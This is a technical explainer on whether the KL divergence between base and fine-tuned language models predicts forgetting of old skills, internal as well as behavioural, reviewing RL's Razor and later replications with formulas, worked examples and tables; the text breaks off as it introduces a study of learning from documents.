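# Can KL divergence predict internal forgetting in fine-tuned language models?

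## What do KL divergence and internal forgetting each measure?

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. The model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the network that determine those probabilities, so that the model gets better at something narrower, such as following instructions or answering chemistry questions. The base model is the model before the training under study, even if it had already been through earlier rounds, and the tuned model is the model after that training.

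Training a model on a new task changes weights that its earlier abilities also depend on, so it can weaken those abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports that one easily computed number, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the outputs of the base and tuned models, predicts how far scores on old tasks fall. Whether it also reflects changes to the computation inside the model is a separate question. Stating that question precisely requires specifying which loss "forgetting" refers to and which KL divergence is measured, since each term covers several quantities.

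### Two ways to fine-tune

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) pairs each prompt with a ready-made answer and raises the probability of that answer. Write x for the prompt, y for the answer and π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives the answer. SFT then drives down

loss = −E[ log π(y|x) ], with y taken from a fixed set of answers.

In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own answers and a reward scores them. Each answer carries a weight A(x, y), the advantage, which is its reward relative to the rewards of other answers to the same prompt:

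loss = −E[ A(x, y) log π(y|x) ], with y sampled from the model itself.

In RL, a worse-than-average answer has a negative advantage, so training lowers its probability. SFT has no such penalty. RL also trains on the model's own answers, so it can only reinforce what the model already writes occasionally, while an SFT dataset can contain answers that the base model would almost never produce.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which a model learned to follow directions through city streets. It was trained with compass directions and then tested with left and right. RL raised the accuracy of single steps on the switched test from 80.8 to 91.8 percent, while SFT lowered it to 1.3 percent. Lambert writes that the SFT model destroyed the spatial reasoning it had started with. The accuracy figure cannot show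 whether this happened, because a model that could still work out the route, but had picked up the habit of answering "north" where the test wanted "left", would also score close to zero.

### KL divergence for a single token

KL divergence puts a number on how far one probability distribution lies from another. For two distributions P and Q over the next token,

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(v) ln( P(v) / Q(v) ), summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

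KL divergence is the average, weighted by P, of the logarithm of the ratio between each token's two probabilities. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural.

Suppose a base model answers a certain kind of question with "Yes" at probability 0.9 and "yes" at 0.1, and fine-tuning reverses these probabilities. The KL divergence is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9) = 0.8 ln 9, or about 1.76 nats. The model capitalises its answers differently but has lost no skill. Swapping two rows of the network's last matrix, which turns the final internal state into a score for each token, could produce exactly this change without altering any other weight.

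The order of P and Q matters. Forward KL, KL(base || tuned), averages over what the base model would have written, so it grows when the tuned model becomes less likely to produce something the base model often produced. Reverse KL, KL(tuned || base), averages over the tuned model's outputs, so it grows when the tuned model writes things the base model was unlikely to write. The two are equal in the "Yes" example but usually differ. If the base model splits its probability 0.99 to 0.01 between two tokens and the tuned model splits it evenly, forward KL is 0.64 nats and reverse KL is 1.61. Shenfeld and colleagues base their prediction on forward KL. The KL penalty common in RL training uses reverse KL because, as Lambert explains, the available samples come from the model being trained.

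Some papers use "forward" and "reverse" KL for a different pair of distributions. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) describes SFT as minimising forward KL and RL as minimising reverse KL, but it compares the tuned model with the optimal policy for the new task, which is the distribution that training aims at, rather than with the base model. At the start of an SFT run, the tuned model is identical to the base model, so the KL between them is zero. The first steps that bring the tuned model nearer to the training answers increase this KL while reducing the KL between the tuned model and the optimal policy.

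### Whole answers, and estimates from samples

Most answers run to many tokens. The KL between two models' distributions over whole answers has the same formula, except that the sum now runs over every possible string. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) puts the number of strings at the vocabulary size raised to the power of the maximum length. With 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary and a limit of 100 tokens per answer, that is 10 to the power of 500, so nobody computes the sum. The probability of a string is a product of next-token probabilities, though, and its logarithm is therefore a sum, which gives

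The KL divergence between P and Q over a whole answer y is the expected sum, over token positions n, of KL( P(next token | y before n) || Q(next token | y before n) ), with y sampled from P.

KL over a whole answer tends to grow with the answer's length. Two models that differ by 0.01 nats per token differ by 10 nats over a thousand-token answer, so a reported KL value is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a sum or an average over tokens.

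In practice, people estimate KL divergence by drawing answers from P and averaging ln( P(y) / Q(y) ) over them. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, note that this estimate is right on average but noisy, and that it can be negative although the true value never is. In the "Yes" example, nine draws in ten give "Yes" and a log-ratio of +2.20, while the tenth gives "yes" and −2.20, so anyone who drew only a "yes" would report a negative KL. A popular correction, which Schulman proposed in 2020, adds Q(y)/P(y) − 1 to each term. The addition averages to zero and keeps every term from going negative. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), where the plain estimate is K1 and the corrected one K3, gives lower variance as the reason practitioners often prefer K3. Amini and colleagues find no general guarantee that K3 has lower variance,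 and in the "Yes" example its variance is higher, at about 1.82 for a single draw compared with 1.74 for K1.

Their own estimator still samples the answer, but it computes the exact KL over the full vocabulary at each position. It is also correct on average, and its variance is never higher than that of the plain estimate. In the one-token example, it returns 1.76 every time.

### The prompts behind the number

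Everything above describes KL on a single prompt, but a published KL is an average over many prompts, and the choice of prompts can matter more than the direction or the estimator. New-task KL uses prompts from the task being trained, while old-task KL uses prompts from tasks the model could already do. The same two models can have a large new-task KL and a near-zero old-task KL, or the reverse.

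Old-task KL seems like the natural place to look for forgetting, and Shenfeld and colleagues note that earlier researchers thought so. But a large language model's earlier tasks are vast in number or even unbounded, so old-task KL can only be measured on the tasks someone thought to include. New-task prompts are already available during training, which is much of the appeal of predicting forgetting from KL on those prompts alone.

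Averaging KL over many prompts can hide a large change on a few of them. Suppose the KL is 5 nats on one prompt in a thousand and zero on the rest. A KL of 5 nats results when the base model is nearly certain of the right answer and the tuned model gives it a probability of about 0.7 percent. The average KL is only 0.005 nats, roughly 350 times smaller than the KL for the harmless swap of "Yes" and "yes", although the model may have lost a skill. Someone who tests 200 prompts drawn at random from the same mixture has about an 82 percent chance of missing the affected kind and measuring a KL of exactly zero.

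### Three things a model can lose

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on English and French, then on English alone. They measured how often it still generated French and how readily French returned when they added it back to the training. They also compared the model's internal activations for coherent French sentences and for the same sentences with the words shuffled. They reasoned that a model that encodes the two alike no longer represents their meaning. The French output disappeared well before the other two measures showed serious decline.

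The first check is for behavioural forgetting, a fall in performance under ordinary prompting. Benchmarks can detect this, but KL on old-task prompts is more sensitive because probabilities can shift a good deal before any answer changes. The second check is whether the behaviour can be recovered. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) note that a different prompt, or brief training on a few old examples, sometimes restores what seemed lost. Researchers call this spurious forgetting when the model had the knowledge all along. The third check is for internal forgetting, which is loss of or damage to the mechanisms that supported the skill.

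Recovering an ability is only indirect evidence that the machinery behind it survived fine-tuning. A failed attempt may only mean that nobody found the right prompt. A successful attempt is weaker evidence the longer the retraining took, since any model will learn French from enough French text. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026), a study of private data that resurfaces after fine-tuning, uses "hidden" only for information that direct prompts seldom recover, and does not conclude from this whether the information is deleted or intact.

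Inside a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, each token becomes a list of numbers, and each layer updates that list using the text before it. The list at a given layer is the model's representation of the input at that layer. A simple classifier can often recover facts about the input from it, such as the language of a sentence. Internal forgetting means that such information is gone, or that the rest of the network can no longer use it. A representation can change without getting worse. For example, a linear network with two layers has the output W₂W₁x. If we replace W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂R⁻¹, for any invertible matrix R, the representation W₁x becomes RW₁x but every output stays the same. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026), a mathematical study of deep linear networks, therefore warns against inferring a change in function from a change in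 representation alone.

A circuit is a subset of the model's components that causally produces a given behaviour. The components are often attention heads, small units within a layer that carry information from one position in the text to another. To test whether a head contributes causally, researchers disable it or overwrite its output and see whether the behaviour fails. This is much better evidence than finding the head active during the behaviour. Circuits and representations can degrade separately. For example, a fact might still be present in the activations after the heads that used to carry it to the answer have stopped doing so. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) measures, at the level of heads, how much a circuit degrades under fine-tuning.

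### Does a change count if no output shows it?

One might object that internal forgetting is an idle notion, and that a model which behaves as before has forgotten nothing. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, developed a formal theory close to this view in November 2025. They treat what a learner knows as a matter of its predictive distribution, the probabilities that its current state implies for whole sequences of future inputs and outputs. To test for forgetting, let the learner generate data from its own predictions and train on them for k steps. Such data contain nothing new to the learner, so if it keeps what it knows, it should on average predict just as it did before. Any gap is a loss. With q for the original predictive distribution and q*ₖ for the average one after the k steps, the propensity to forget at time t is

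Γₖ(t) = D( q || q*ₖ ),

where D is some measure of divergence, for instance KL when the task is classification. To estimate it, they clone the learner many times, let each clone train on its own guesses, and pool the clones' predictions. They also prove that an exact Bayesian learner has Γ equal to zero, however much its beliefs move in response to real data.

So even where D is KL, Γ differs from the KL between the base and tuned models, which reflects both what the model learned and what it lost. For example, a Bayesian learner that updates on surprising data would have a large KL between its predictions before and after the update, but it would have forgotten nothing as this theory defines forgetting.

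The definition still concerns only behaviour, and it deliberately excludes changes to state that never influences behaviour, such as unused memory. One of the theory's thought experiments swaps the labels on the outputs of a well-trained two-class classifier without changing any parameters. Sanati and colleagues count this as forgetting. Someone concerned with the internal computation would conclude that nothing was forgotten, since everything is still in place and a second swap undoes the first. The model that swapped "Yes" for "yes" is nearly the same case.

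Critics of a behavioural definition of forgetting usually object that a change with no effect on today's prompts may have one under other prompts or after further training. The two sides disagree less about other prompts than it seems, because the predictive distribution is meant to cover all of the learner's behaviour. A loss that appears only under an unusual prompt therefore counts as forgetting under Sanati and colleagues' definition. A KL averaged over new-task prompts can still miss that loss, and Sanati and colleagues observe that existing measures, including the KL of Shenfeld and colleagues, each cover only a restricted set of inputs.

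Further training is harder to account for in the theory. Two networks can give identical outputs for every input and still have different weights, so the next training step may affect them differently. The simulation that defines the predictive distribution holds the learner's way of predicting fixed, so the two networks have the same predictive distribution. Yet the theory's statement of scope includes stored examples that later training will draw on, and these also matter only once training continues. On this broader reading, the theory also covers an internal change that leaves a skill easier to destroy later. The only changes still in dispute are those that no prompt or training could reveal, and those seem safe to ignore.

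It is less clear how often deferred effects matter in practice. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull, one from the image-breeding project Picbreeder and one trained conventionally. Their internals look very different, and adjusting the Picbreeder network internally can make the skull wink while most of the picture stays orderly. The paper argues that such differences affect generalisation and continual learning, but a comparison of two small networks drawing one image is weak evidence about language models. *Sleeping Secrets* cites more relevant earlier findings that later updates can change whether people can extract previously learned information from a model.

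### How KL could mislead

Shenfeld and colleagues say they lack a mechanistic account of why a larger KL on the new task should disrupt old knowledge. Without one, there are two ways KL can be a poor guide to what happens inside the model.

KL can be large even when the old computation is intact. The capital letter is a trivial example. Palit and colleagues describe a more serious one, in which a model trains on new facts, its recall of some old facts collapses, and that recall then partly returns even though the old facts never reappear in the training data. They tracked recall rather than KL, but the collapse means that the model's outputs on those prompts had changed a lot, and the recovery means that much of the knowledge had survived.

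KL may also be small even when a model's internals have changed. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) describes networks that rehearsed earlier tasks and kept their performance on them, even though their representations of those tasks drifted further with each new task. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), networks with different training histories reached similar accuracy but kept measurably different representations in their deeper layers. Both results concern accuracy, which can stay the same while output probabilities shift, so they don't show that KL was small. A changed representation is also not necessarily damaged, as the matrix R showed. A convincing case of hidden damage would need a model whose outputs barely changed on the measured prompts, but which then did worse than its base model on other prompts or in later training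 because of its internal changes.

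## What is the evidence that KL on the new task predicts forgetting?

Most of the evidence comes from a study Shenfeld and colleagues released in September 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. They wanted to explain why SFT and RL can teach a model a new task equally well but leave it with very different scores on tasks it could already do. They arrived at KL after trying several other explanations.

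### Equal gains, unequal losses

The language-model experiments used Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, which has about three billion weights, and three new tasks: maths problems from the Open-Reasoner-Zero dataset, chemistry questions from SciKnowEval, and ToolAlpaca, in which the model must call software tools correctly. In a fourth experiment, OpenVLA 7B, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, learned to pick up a can in a simulator.

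Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting in the language models with six general benchmarks: HellaSwag and Winogrande (common sense), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MMLU (exam knowledge), IFEval (following instructions about format), and HumanEval (programming). For the robot, they measured forgetting on an old skill, opening and closing drawers.

The RL runs on language models used GRPO, which computes advantages within a group of 64 sampled answers to each prompt. Correct answers received a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0. These runs omitted the KL penalty common in RL, so no explicit penalty kept the models close to the base model.

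SFT trains a model to imitate complete answers, but the maths dataset supplied only final results. The researchers sampled up to 16 solutions per problem from DeepSeek R1, a stronger model, and kept one that reached the right result. They obtained correct solutions for 96 percent of the problems this way. GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers. In these two tasks, SFT therefore trained Qwen on text written by other models, while RL trained it on its own text.

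A higher learning rate can improve new-task accuracy but cause more forgetting, so comparing one SFT model with one RL model would provide little evidence. The researchers instead trained dozens of models with different settings and plotted each model's new-task accuracy against its old-task score. The outer edge of these points, called the Pareto frontier, consists of models that no other model beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. The researchers fitted a curve through the models within two accuracy points of this frontier.

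RL's curve was nearly flat, meaning that models got better at the new task with almost no loss on the old ones. SFT's curve fell, and in maths old-task scores dropped sharply even when gains on the new task were small. In chemistry and tool use, the steep losses came as accuracy on the new task approached its highest levels. The settings listed for the language models give 80 combinations for SFT and only ten for RL, so a wider search does not explain RL's better curve. SFT on the chemistry questions gave the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, although the larger models started from higher scores.

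### A small network with many right answers

RL on a language model takes a lot of compute, and finding a predictor of forgetting requires many training runs. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore built a small version of the problem, ParityMNIST, from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A network sees a digit and outputs probabilities for the labels 0 to 9, but it only has to get the parity right. For a picture of a 6, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 all count as correct. Language tasks can also have many different correct answers.

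The network has three layers of weights. Its input is an image plus one number, which is +1 for a digit and −1 for a picture of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset. It first learns both tasks together from 500 images of each kind, with each digit image labeled as a random digit of the correct parity. This pretrained network serves as the base model. Fine-tuning then uses digits alone, and the drop in FashionMNIST accuracy measures how much the network has forgotten.

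The researchers fine-tuned this network in five ways. They ran GRPO with and without a KL penalty, rewarding any label of the right parity. They also ran SFT on three datasets. The first labelled every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1. The second used labels picked at random, either 0 or 4 for even digits and either 1 or 5 for odd ones. The third used "oracle" labels, computed to keep the network as close as possible to its starting point while still scoring perfectly.

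The researchers trained networks with each method using 15 learning rates, two learning-rate schedules, and one or two passes over the data. Including checkpoints saved during training, this produced about 500 networks per method. As in the language models, networks trained with RL lost the old skill more slowly than those trained with ordinary SFT. But when the researchers plotted the loss on FashionMNIST against forward KL on the digits, the networks from all the methods fell along a single curve, including those from the two ordinary SFT datasets, which had different trade-offs between learning and forgetting. A quadratic fit accounted for 96 percent of the variance in forgetting (R² = 0.96).

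The sweep has only 60 combinations of settings per method, so most of the 500 networks are snapshots of the same training runs at different times, not independent trials. KL and forgetting both tend to grow during training, and anything else that grows with training time would also correlate with forgetting within a run. Training time cannot easily explain why different methods share one curve, which is the more impressive part of the result.

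For the language models, the same kind of fit gave an R² of 0.71, leaving more than a quarter of the variance unexplained. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the extra scatter to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, and note that the residuals average zero. However, the residuals of any least-squares quadratic with a constant term average zero, whether the scatter comes from noise or from a cause of forgetting that KL doesn't measure. Lambert, who is surprised that KL on new-task prompts predicts losses on other tasks at all, cites the image network's R² of 0.96. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) later checked for a relation between KL and forgetting under GRPO and found none.

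### Other candidates

The ParityMNIST experiments also compared forward KL with other predictors of forgetting. Each figure below is the R² of a quadratic fit to forgetting in the small image network.

| Change between the base and tuned networks | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the sum of absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| L2 (straight-line) distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
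| Weight change, L2, with weights that matter more to the old task counting more | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm (the most that a layer's change can stretch an input) | 0.58 |
| Weight change, L1 (sum of absolute changes) | 0.34 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |

Shenfeld and colleagues write that no other measure predicts forgetting nearly as well as forward KL, which is too strong given the 0.93 for reverse KL. The clearer gap is between KL in either direction and the measures of weights or activations.

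They also examined an earlier suggestion that RL changes only a few weights, which might explain why it forgets less. They traced this sparsity to bfloat16, a number format with so little precision that very small updates round to zero. When they repeated the training in a more precise format, the sparsity disappeared and the models performed identically.

The activation rows are the most relevant to internal forgetting. Activations shifted during training, but the same amount of shift went with different amounts of forgetting under different training methods, so activation change is a poor predictor of scores. However, a plain distance between activations also counts harmless changes, such as replacing W₁x with RW₁x and correcting for it in the next layer, so this result doesn't show that the network's internals have little to do with forgetting. It is also unclear which images the researchers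 used for this measurement, so Sakana AI's replication code computes it on both digits and clothing.

There is no direct figure for how well KL tracks activation change, but the table can be used to estimate a range. In this network, KL predicts forgetting almost perfectly, so it must be related to activation change about as strongly as forgetting is. If both fits used the same networks, the fitted curves for KL and L2 activation change share about 35 to 74 percent of their variance. KL is therefore only a moderate guide to how far the activations have moved, even when it closely predicts behaviour.

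### Changing the KL on purpose

A close correlation doesn't show whether a low KL prevents forgetting or merely accompanies it. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with oracle labels. For each digit, they computed the distribution over labels that gives a perfect score while staying as close as possible to the base network's own probabilities, and drew training labels from it. If KL governs forgetting, SFT on these labels should cause less forgetting than any other method, and it did, retaining more of the old skill than RL. Sakana AI's code lists the paper's result as a tie with RL. Either way, changing only the labels took SFT from a worse trade-off than RL's to one at least as good.

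In another test, they trained a network with RL and then used its outputs as SFT labels for a second network. The second network matched the first on both digits and clothing, within noise. This suggests that forgetting depends on the distribution the network ends up with, whichever algorithm produced it.

For each training step, they also compared the direction in which the weights moved with the direction that would raise the error on FashionMNIST fastest. The two directions were closer for steps that caused a larger KL change on the digits.

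These experiments make a causal link more plausible, but changing the labels affects other things besides KL. Labels that resemble what the network already outputs also produce smaller errors, and so smaller weight updates. Low-KL targets protected the old skill in this network, but we can't tell from these results whether the low KL itself was responsible or some other effect of those targets.

Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own answers and penalizes wrong ones. Either difference could explain why RL protects old skills. To separate their effects, the researchers trained Qwen on the chemistry questions with four methods.

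| | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the model itself | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Answers from elsewhere | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce samples answers from the model and trains only on the correct ones. SimPO trains the model to prefer a given correct answer to a wrong one written, in this case, by another model. 1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO much like SFT. 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO, which use the model's own answers, reached the same accuracy as the other two methods with a much smaller KL. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that training on the model's own answers, not pushing down wrong answers, limits forgetting.

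They present this as evidence against Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, whom they describe as crediting negative examples. In the June 2026 version of that paper, Lai and colleagues instead argue that RL concentrates its updates on questions the model can already answer to some extent and changes little in response to questions beyond its ability. The comparison of four methods cannot rule this out, because when every sampled answer to a question is wrong, GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce make no update, while SFT and SimPO still train on that question.

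### Why RL might stay close to the base model

Shenfeld and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that RL should end up close to where it began. Suppose the picture shows an even digit, and any even label counts as correct. The base network gives probability 0.30 to the label 0, 0.10 to each of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and 0.30 to the odd labels combined, so it is right 70 percent of the time.

One way to make it fully correct is to delete the odd labels and divide the remaining probabilities by 0.7. The label 0 then has a probability of about 0.43, and each of the other even labels about 0.14. Every even label becomes more likely by the same factor, 1/0.7, so the reverse KL is ln(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats. Another way, which also scores 100 percent, is to answer 0 every time. This raises the probability of that label from 0.30 to 1, so the reverse KL is ln(1/0.30), or 1.20 nats.

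No fully correct policy has a lower reverse KL than the renormalised one. To see why, let p be the base distribution, S the set of correct labels, and q any distribution that gives probability only to labels in S. Then

KL(q || p) = KL(q || p restricted to S and renormalised) − ln p(S).

The last term is the same for every such q, and the term before it is zero only when q is the renormalised distribution.

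RL resembles this operation. The model samples answers, and a reward of 0 removes the wrong ones. The remaining answers follow the model's own distribution, renormalised over correct answers, and the gradient step moves the model towards that distribution. *RL's Razor* treats training as many rounds of this filtering and fitting, and concludes in a theorem that the model converges to the fully correct policy with the lowest reverse KL from its starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues call this a conservative projection. SFT has no such tendency, because its labels need not follow the model's distribution and could, for example, be all zeros.

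The proof assumes that the model's possible policies form an exponential family, a mathematically convenient class, and that each round fits the filtered distribution almost exactly. The researchers acknowledge that the policies a neural network can represent do not generally form such a family. The assumption about fitting matters at least as much, because the reward alone does not favour the renormalised policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that a reward of 0 or 1 gives the same score to every fully correct distribution, including one that repeats a single answer. A KL penalty can break the tie, but the language-model experiments did not use one, so any preference for the renormalised policy must come from the way training proceeds.

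Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, show that GRPO's updates can lead somewhere else. A correct answer that is already likely appears more often among the samples, so it receives more of the upward pushes. For two correct answers y₁ and y₂, they derive

expected change in ln( π(y₁) / π(y₂) ) = η A K ( π(y₁) − π(y₂) ),

where η is the learning rate, A the advantage that correct answers share, and K the number of samples per prompt. Renormalising would keep the ratio fixed, but under this formula the likelier answer keeps gaining on the other. In the digit example, 0 pulls away from 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the model drifts towards always answering 0. Lochab and colleagues observed this kind of collapse in a small simulation with three correct outputs, where the output that the model favoured at the start eventually took most of the probability.

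A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. The model has one adjustable score per label and starts from the probabilities above, with the odd labels at 0.06 each. It follows the exact gradient of the expected reward in tiny steps. When its accuracy reaches 99 percent, label 0 has about 94 percent of the probability on even labels, compared with 43 percent if the base model's probabilities are renormalised over those labels. The reverse KL is then about 0.92 nats. A policy with the same accuracy that kept the base model's proportions would have a reverse KL of 0.31 nats.

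A real network shares its weights across many inputs, so it might not behave like this model. But in the experiments, RL did reach a given accuracy with a smaller KL than SFT. This result is better evidence than the theorem for the claim that RL stays close to the base model.

The theorem is also about reverse KL, whereas the empirical relation with forgetting uses forward KL. Forward KL is infinite if the tuned model gives zero probability to anything the base model might output. In the digit example, it is infinite for both fully correct policies, so it does not distinguish them. The oracle labels have the same problem. The formula in *RL's Razor* defines them as the fully correct distribution with the lowest forward KL, but every fully correct distribution has infinite forward KL unless the base network never errs. Sakana AI's code uses the base probabilities renormalised over the correct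 labels, which is the fully correct distribution with the lowest reverse KL.

In practice, networks never assign a probability of exactly zero, so forward KL stays finite, but it grows as errors become rarer. Suppose the total probability on odd labels falls from 0.30 to 0.01, while the relative proportions within the even labels and within the odd labels stay the same. Forward KL is then 0.78 nats. If the total falls to 0.0001, forward KL rises to 2.15 nats, although accuracy improves by only about one percentage point and the preferences among even labels don't change. Another policy has the same 99 percent accuracy as the first, but gives 0.986 to label 0 and 0.001 to each of the other even labels. Its forward KL is 2.51 nats. Forward KL therefore ranks the two policies with equal accuracy in the same order as reverse KL. Across different accuracies, it also reflects how thoroughly the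 model has learned the new task, which complicates its use as a measure of damage to old ones.

### What happened to the representations

Shenfeld and colleagues recognise that a benchmark score may fall for superficial reasons, such as a mismatch in answer format. They therefore compared the base and tuned models' representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the fine-tuning tasks. Their score depends on which paragraphs each model represents as similar, and it equals 1 when these local relationships are the same in both models. Rotating all the activations together doesn't change the score, so it ignores some harmless changes that a plain distance between activations would count.

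On ordinary text that was not part of the training, the RL models' representations scored 0.94 for similarity to the base model's, while the SFT models' scored 0.56. The SFT and RL models had reached similar accuracy on the new task, so the gap is not due to one method having learned more of it. Because SFT changed how the model represents ordinary text, its lower benchmark scores are also less likely to be only a matter of answer format.

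The direction of the result is consistent with KL reflecting internal change, because RL also had the lower KL. But the two training methods differ in other ways too. For instance, SFT trained on text by other models, which could alter representations for reasons that KL does not capture. Testing whether KL tracks internal change would require measuring representational similarity in many runs, including SFT runs with a low KL and RL runs with a high one, and plotting it against KL. The researchers did this kind of analysis for forgetting, but not for the Wikipedia scores.

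A score of 0.56 also does not establish that an old skill has been lost. The representations of paragraphs can have new neighbours while the information needed for a task remains available to later layers. *RL's Razor* says the shifts under SFT "manifest as catastrophic forgetting", but the experiment did not test whether they caused the fall in scores. Testing that would require intervening on the representations, for example by restoring the old activations and checking whether the skill returned.

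Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that interference between representations and limits on the network's capacity might explain the link between KL and forgetting. They tested neither explanation, so they still lack a mechanistic account.

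## Does the relation hold in other language models and tasks?

Shenfeld and colleagues' R² of 0.71 came from one family of language models, trained and tested under one protocol. Other groups have checked the relation and found it weaker and less regular. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* found no relation under GRPO, and two other studies report correlations between about −0.55 and +0.54. Much of the disagreement comes from how each study chose and pooled its runs.

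### Eighteen runs on two small models

*Retaining by Doing*, released in October 2025, compares SFT and RL on three tasks: the benchmarks IFEval and MMLU, and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. After training a model on one task, the researchers tested it on the other two, on competition maths and on two safety benchmarks. They define forgetting as the average fall in accuracy on the tasks it was not trained on.

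They trained each model in three ways. SFT used correct answers from a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Self-SFT used correct answers that the base model wrote before training. GRPO, the RL method, used answers that the model wrote during training. For two of their models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, they also estimated forward KL from 100 evaluation examples. Each cell in the table below gives the forward KL, then the accuracy points lost on old tasks.

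| Model, new task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, IFEval | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama, MMLU | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen, IFEval | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

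Across the 18 runs, the Pearson correlation r between KL and forgetting is 0.52. This statistic measures how closely points follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Squaring r gives an R² of 0.27, so a straight line in KL accounts for about a quarter of the variance in forgetting. Even if the runs were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for r with 18 runs would be about 0.07 to 0.79.

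GRPO had the lowest KL and the least forgetting in every row, which is consistent with *RL's Razor*. The relation does not hold consistently between the two kinds of SFT. Training on the model's own answers gave a lower KL in five of the six rows but less forgetting in only three. In both models, the SFT run with the larger KL had less forgetting after training on MMLU or Countdown.

Some of these reversals are too small to mean much. The two Llama runs on Countdown differ by only 1.1 points in forgetting, and the two Qwen runs on Countdown differ by only 6 percent in KL. The reversal in Llama's MMLU runs is harder to dismiss, because the run with the larger KL lost 5.7 points less. KL tracks forgetting even less well between rows. Qwen lost 14 points after Self-SFT on MMLU with a KL of 3.0, while Llama lost nothing after GRPO on Countdown with a KL of 70.6.

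### Why the pooled correlation is low

KL values in the hundreds are plausible only as sums over all the tokens in an answer. The Countdown prompt includes an instruction to think before answering, so longer answers may explain part of the gap between the KL values for Countdown and MMLU. Pooling the tasks therefore mixes how much each token's distribution changed with how many tokens each task needs.

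Linear measures such as r² also understate curved relations. Suppose four models have KLs of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 and lose 0, 10, 20 and 30 points. KL predicts forgetting perfectly, yet r² is only 0.68. The quadratic that Shenfeld and colleagues fitted can follow a curve, so its R² is never lower than r² on the same data. Replacing KL with its logarithm in the 18 runs raises r from 0.52 to 0.62.

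The differences between tasks matter more. With KL on a log scale, subtracting each table row's average from its runs limits the comparison to one model and one task at a time. The correlation then rises to 0.80 and r² to 0.64, close to the original 0.71.

This apparent replication depends on the GRPO runs. Without them, the within-row correlation among the remaining 12 runs is 0.01. Almost all of the fit within tasks therefore comes from one difference, repeated six times: RL produces a lower KL and less forgetting than SFT. Any other difference between RL and SFT would produce the same correlation. The GRPO runs also used a KL penalty, so the researchers partly imposed the low KL themselves.

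Six pairs of SFT runs are too few to show that KL is useless for predicting forgetting within SFT, though, especially since the two KLs differ by less than a factor of two in five of the pairs. Shenfeld and colleagues varied the learning rate widely within each method, which spread out both KL and forgetting and made a relation much easier to see. R² can be high in one controlled set of runs even if the correlation is low among runs that differ in task, answer length and data but hardly at all in training intensity.

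Noise in the KL estimates is a weaker explanation. Random error in KL multiplies the correlation by the square root of the share of the KL variance that is not error. To lower r from 0.84 (the square root of 0.71) to 0.52, error would have to make up more than 60 percent of the variance in the measured KLs. That is implausible even with only 100 examples per estimate, because the measured KLs range from 0.4 to 1,254.7, though error could easily reverse the order of close values such as 846.6 and 896.1.

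### Learning from documents

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) provide a second check that doesn't depend on comparing SFT with RL. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, they trained models on plain documents, which come with no reward for RL. They used two collections, KUP, with 5,000 synthetic news passages describing changes in the world, and BioASQ, with 3,226 biomedical documents.

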